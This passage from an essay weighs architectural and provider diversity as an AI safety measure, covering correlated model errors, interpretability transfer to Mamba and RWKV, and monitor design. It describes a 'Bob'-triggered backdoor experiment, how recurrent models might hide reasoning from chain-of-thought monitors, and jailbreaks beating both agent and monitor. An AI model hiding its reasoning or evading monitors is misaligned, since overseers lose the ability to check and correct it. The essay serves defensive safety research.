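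According to *Revisiting the Software Monoculture* (Dash, 2006), the report received both praise and criticism, and Geer's employer fired him over it. An obvious objection is that a company with three operating systems has three sets of flaws to fix, and an attacker may need only one flaw to get into its network. But the same company is better off against a worm that tries to disable every computer at once, because some of its machines will probably survive.

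Microsoft later announced that it would scramble code in Windows Vista to make the system more resistant to viruses and worms, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Scrambling makes copies of a program differ between computers, so an attack that depends on the exact arrangement of one copy may fail on another. Geer felt vindicated by the company's direction but insisted that the risks of the monoculture had not changed.

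The results in *Snare* suggest that an AI developer might be able to do something similar by fine-tuning copies of a model differently. This would be much cheaper than building a second architecture, though ordinary fine-tuning may protect the copies less well.

### What a mixed panel buys today

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a group of models gains from variety. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on the answers to two-option questions about common misconceptions. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70, so by the formula for effective votes, the ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The group was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference small enough to be chance, and a group of forty copies also did no better than a single copy.

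The researchers then compared models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM families. Errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At 0.40, ten forecasters are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, the same as Kohli found for nine models. But that would require ten different models, and the study had only four. One of each would be equivalent to about 1.8 independent forecasters. A panel of five Llama copies and five Qwen copies would be equivalent to about 1.9, because copies of the same model still make similar mistakes.

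If two models are each wrong on 30% of questions, both are wrong on about 23% when the correlation between their errors is 0.68, and on about 17% when it is 0.40. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 9%. Replacing a copy with a model from another family therefore helps, but the two models would still agree on many wrong answers.

Begin and colleagues also looked for the cause of the correlation between copies, concentrating on preference training, a form of post-training that teaches a model to give the kind of answer people prefer. In the Tulu 3 models, preference training raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. At the larger size, accuracy also rose, from 67.9% to 78.1%.

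These tests compared each model only with copies of itself. Preference training makes a model more consistent, and a consistent model repeats its mistakes. The tests don't show that preference training makes different companies' models fail together, though work by Goel and colleagues suggests that instruction tuning may.

Telling each Llama copy to play a different role, such as a skeptic or an expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44, with no sign of lower accuracy. Changing the prompt added almost as much variety as changing the model. However, Begin and colleagues didn't report the accuracy of a mixed panel, and they used small models and a single set of questions. All four model families are transformers, so the study can't show what a state-space model would add.

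### The case for a single architecture

Supporting a second architecture takes people and money. Littlewood and colleagues note that every extra version of a program needs its own development and testing, and that someone has to coordinate the teams. Language models have made extra versions of ordinary software much cheaper, and according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started experimenting with them again. But extra versions of a large language model are still expensive, and they also need separate safety tests and often separate defenses. For example, a pure Mamba model can't use a patch for repeated-token failures in attention layers, but it does need a defense against hidden-state poisoning, which a transformer doesn't.

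Suppose splitting the safety work between two architectures raises each model's failure rate from 1% to 2%, and the correlation between their failures is 0.3. If both models must fail for harm to occur, the risk falls from 1% with two identical models to 0.6% with two different ones. If one failure is enough, the risk rises from 1% to 3.4%. So using a different architecture for a monitor may be worth the higher failure rate, but splitting the work increases the risk where any single failure could be disastrous.

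Separation can also keep people from helping one another. Airbus used different processors and different versions of the flight-control software in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft. Boeing also used different processors in the 777, but decided against different software versions because keeping them independent would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Boeing relied on that communication to catch errors in the requirements. AI laboratories face a similar choice. Sharing safety methods makes their models more alike, but it also lets laboratories learn from one another's mistakes.

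### Do interpretability tools carry over?

Interpretability tools let researchers examine or change what happens inside a model. If these tools worked only on transformers, a second architecture would be harder to oversee. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three of them on Mamba and RWKV, both recurrent neural networks (RNNs).

One tool, steering, takes the average difference between a model's internal vectors when it shows a behavior and when it doesn't, and adds that difference while the model runs. Steering worked on the recurrent models, but often more weakly than on transformers. It changed the probability of a behavior by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and by at most 0.20 in BTLM, a transformer of similar size with the same pre-training data. It had little effect in either model on sycophancy,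 the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Paulo and colleagues could also steer the recurrent models by changing the hidden state directly, but combining the two methods increased the effect only slightly.

The tuned lens uses the vectors in a middle layer to predict the next token. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, these predictions improved steadily from layer to layer.

A third experiment tested whether researchers could find the right answer inside a model that was giving a wrong one. Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer incorrectly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors, on easy questions without "Bob" and tested them on hard questions with it. They also built detectors for the mode that "Bob" triggered. In the table, 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect score.

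| Tool | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Probe, difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| "Bob" detector, logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| "Bob" detector, difference in means | 0.82 | 0.85 |

The probes worked slightly better on Mamba and the detectors slightly better on the transformer. On two arithmetic tasks, modular addition and squaring, the probes did about as well as guessing with both models.

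The tools probably carried over so well because they use the vectors that pass from one layer to the next, which all these models have. Other tools depend on attention weights, which have no direct counterpart in a pure state-space model. Paulo and colleagues didn't test methods that trace a behavior to particular components. Since then, researchers have used sparse autoencoders to compare features in Mamba and transformers, and Michalak and Abreu have traced retrieval in hybrids to a few attention heads. Researchers can therefore reuse some existing tools on a new architecture, but they have to check that each one still works.

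### Would more recurrence hide a model's reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or monitor can read it for signs of trouble. This safeguard is useful partly because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't work through a long chain of dependent steps without writing some of them out.

An LSTM doesn't have this restriction. Its state after 10,000 tokens is the result of 10,000 nonlinear updates, so it could in principle work through thousands of dependent steps while writing only filler. If developers went back to this kind of recurrence for large models, the written reasoning might show much less of what the models were doing.

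Mamba's recurrence is too limited to avoid the restriction, so Mamba should also have to write out long calculations. Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention can be more powerful if their developers allow a correction strength above 1. A model with these layers might correctly track the contents of five boxes through a long list of swaps but write down only the final arrangement, so a monitor couldn't check the steps.

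Recurrence over depth, in which a model runs the same layers more than once, is a separate concern. GLM-5.4 runs its middle 28 layers twice, which adds 28 layers to the hidden part of its computation. A model that could repeat its layers hundreds of times would have much less need to write out intermediate steps. Avoiding state-space models wouldn't prevent this, because attention layers can be repeated too.

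This argument is based on how the models compute, not on measurements. To test it, researchers could give a transformer and a hybrid the same training and then delete or scramble parts of their written reasoning. If the hybrid's accuracy fell less, it would probably be doing more of its reasoning internally. Even in today's transformers, written reasoning is an incomplete record. Their caches hold information that never appears in the text, and a model's written explanation may not match how it reached its answer.

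### Other ways to add variety

Architecture is one of the more expensive things a developer can vary. The table compares it with some alternatives.

| What to vary | Failures it might separate | Evidence so far | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Lost details, long-text failures | One Mamba model resembled outside models less than its transformer sibling did | Needs its own software, tests and defenses |
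| Training data | Shared false beliefs, badly trained tokens | Hard to isolate in existing models | Public text overlaps |
| Post-training or prompts | Shared habits and refusals | Different roles lowered correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 (Begin and colleagues) | Retraining can damage safety training |
| Provider | Several of the above at once | Different model families lowered correlation from 0.68 to 0.40 (Begin and colleagues) | Providers may share data or a teacher |
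| Non-neural checks | Errors of judgment that all models share | Not measured on the same scale | Cover only what someone can write as a rule |

Switching to another provider is the simplest option for most companies, because they can buy access to a model without training one. But both providers' models may have been trained on outputs from the same teacher model.

Non-neural checks differ the most from a language model. For example, a payment system can refuse any transfer above $10,000 without a person's signature. A prompt can't change a fixed rule, so a jailbreak that works on both the agent and its monitor still wouldn't get such a transfer through. The rule won't stop a hundred fraudulent transfers of $9,000, though, and people who write ordinary code also overlook the same cases as one another, as Knight and Leveson's students did. Such checks work best for actions with clear limits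 and are little help in judging whether an essay is misleading.

A second architecture makes the most sense where the designs have different known weaknesses and both must fail for harm to occur. For example, a monitor with a fixed-size memory might notice something in a long record of an agent's actions that a transformer misses because its attention is spread over so many tokens. For this to help, the monitor would have to be good enough at detecting problems, and the system would have to act on its alert even if other monitors raised none.

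### Who recommends what

Several people and organizations recommend more variety, usually in more than architecture. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* advises companies that use several AI agents to include human review, rule-based checks and judges with different training backgrounds. It says that using different architectures and providers is not enough, but it bases this on the study by Kim and colleagues, which is weak evidence about architecture. It also recommends treating unanimous agreement on an ambiguous question as a possible warning sign.

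Begin and colleagues suggest that prediction markets should monitor the effective number of independent forecasters and consider requiring traders to disclose which models they use. This would make it easier to notice when many apparently separate traders are running the same model.

prue (2025), in *AI in Government*, wants governments to buy from a range of model suppliers, with the strictest requirements for uses such as national security and the courts. The post also recommends different kinds of chips, and cites a former US Defense Department policy that required at least two factories to be able to make critical military electronics. A fault in NVIDIA's chips or drivers could stop a transformer and a Mamba model at the same time, so a government that varied only the architecture would still have this problem.

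Dung and Mai note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both describe defense in depth, the use of several safeguards in case one fails, as part of their approach to safety. This doesn't mean the companies endorse using different architectures. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many current alignment techniques can fail in the same ways. They also quote the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, which found that no current method reliably prevents even overtly unsafe outputs. That finding supports using several safeguards, but it doesn't favor any particular architecture.

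Littlewood and colleagues report that the 1992 civil aviation guidelines didn't require different versions of the same software. A company could offer them as an alternative to some other safety practices, but it had to demonstrate the specific benefits it claimed. Under the same rule, an AI developer would have to test the main model and its monitor on the same inputs and count how often both failed.
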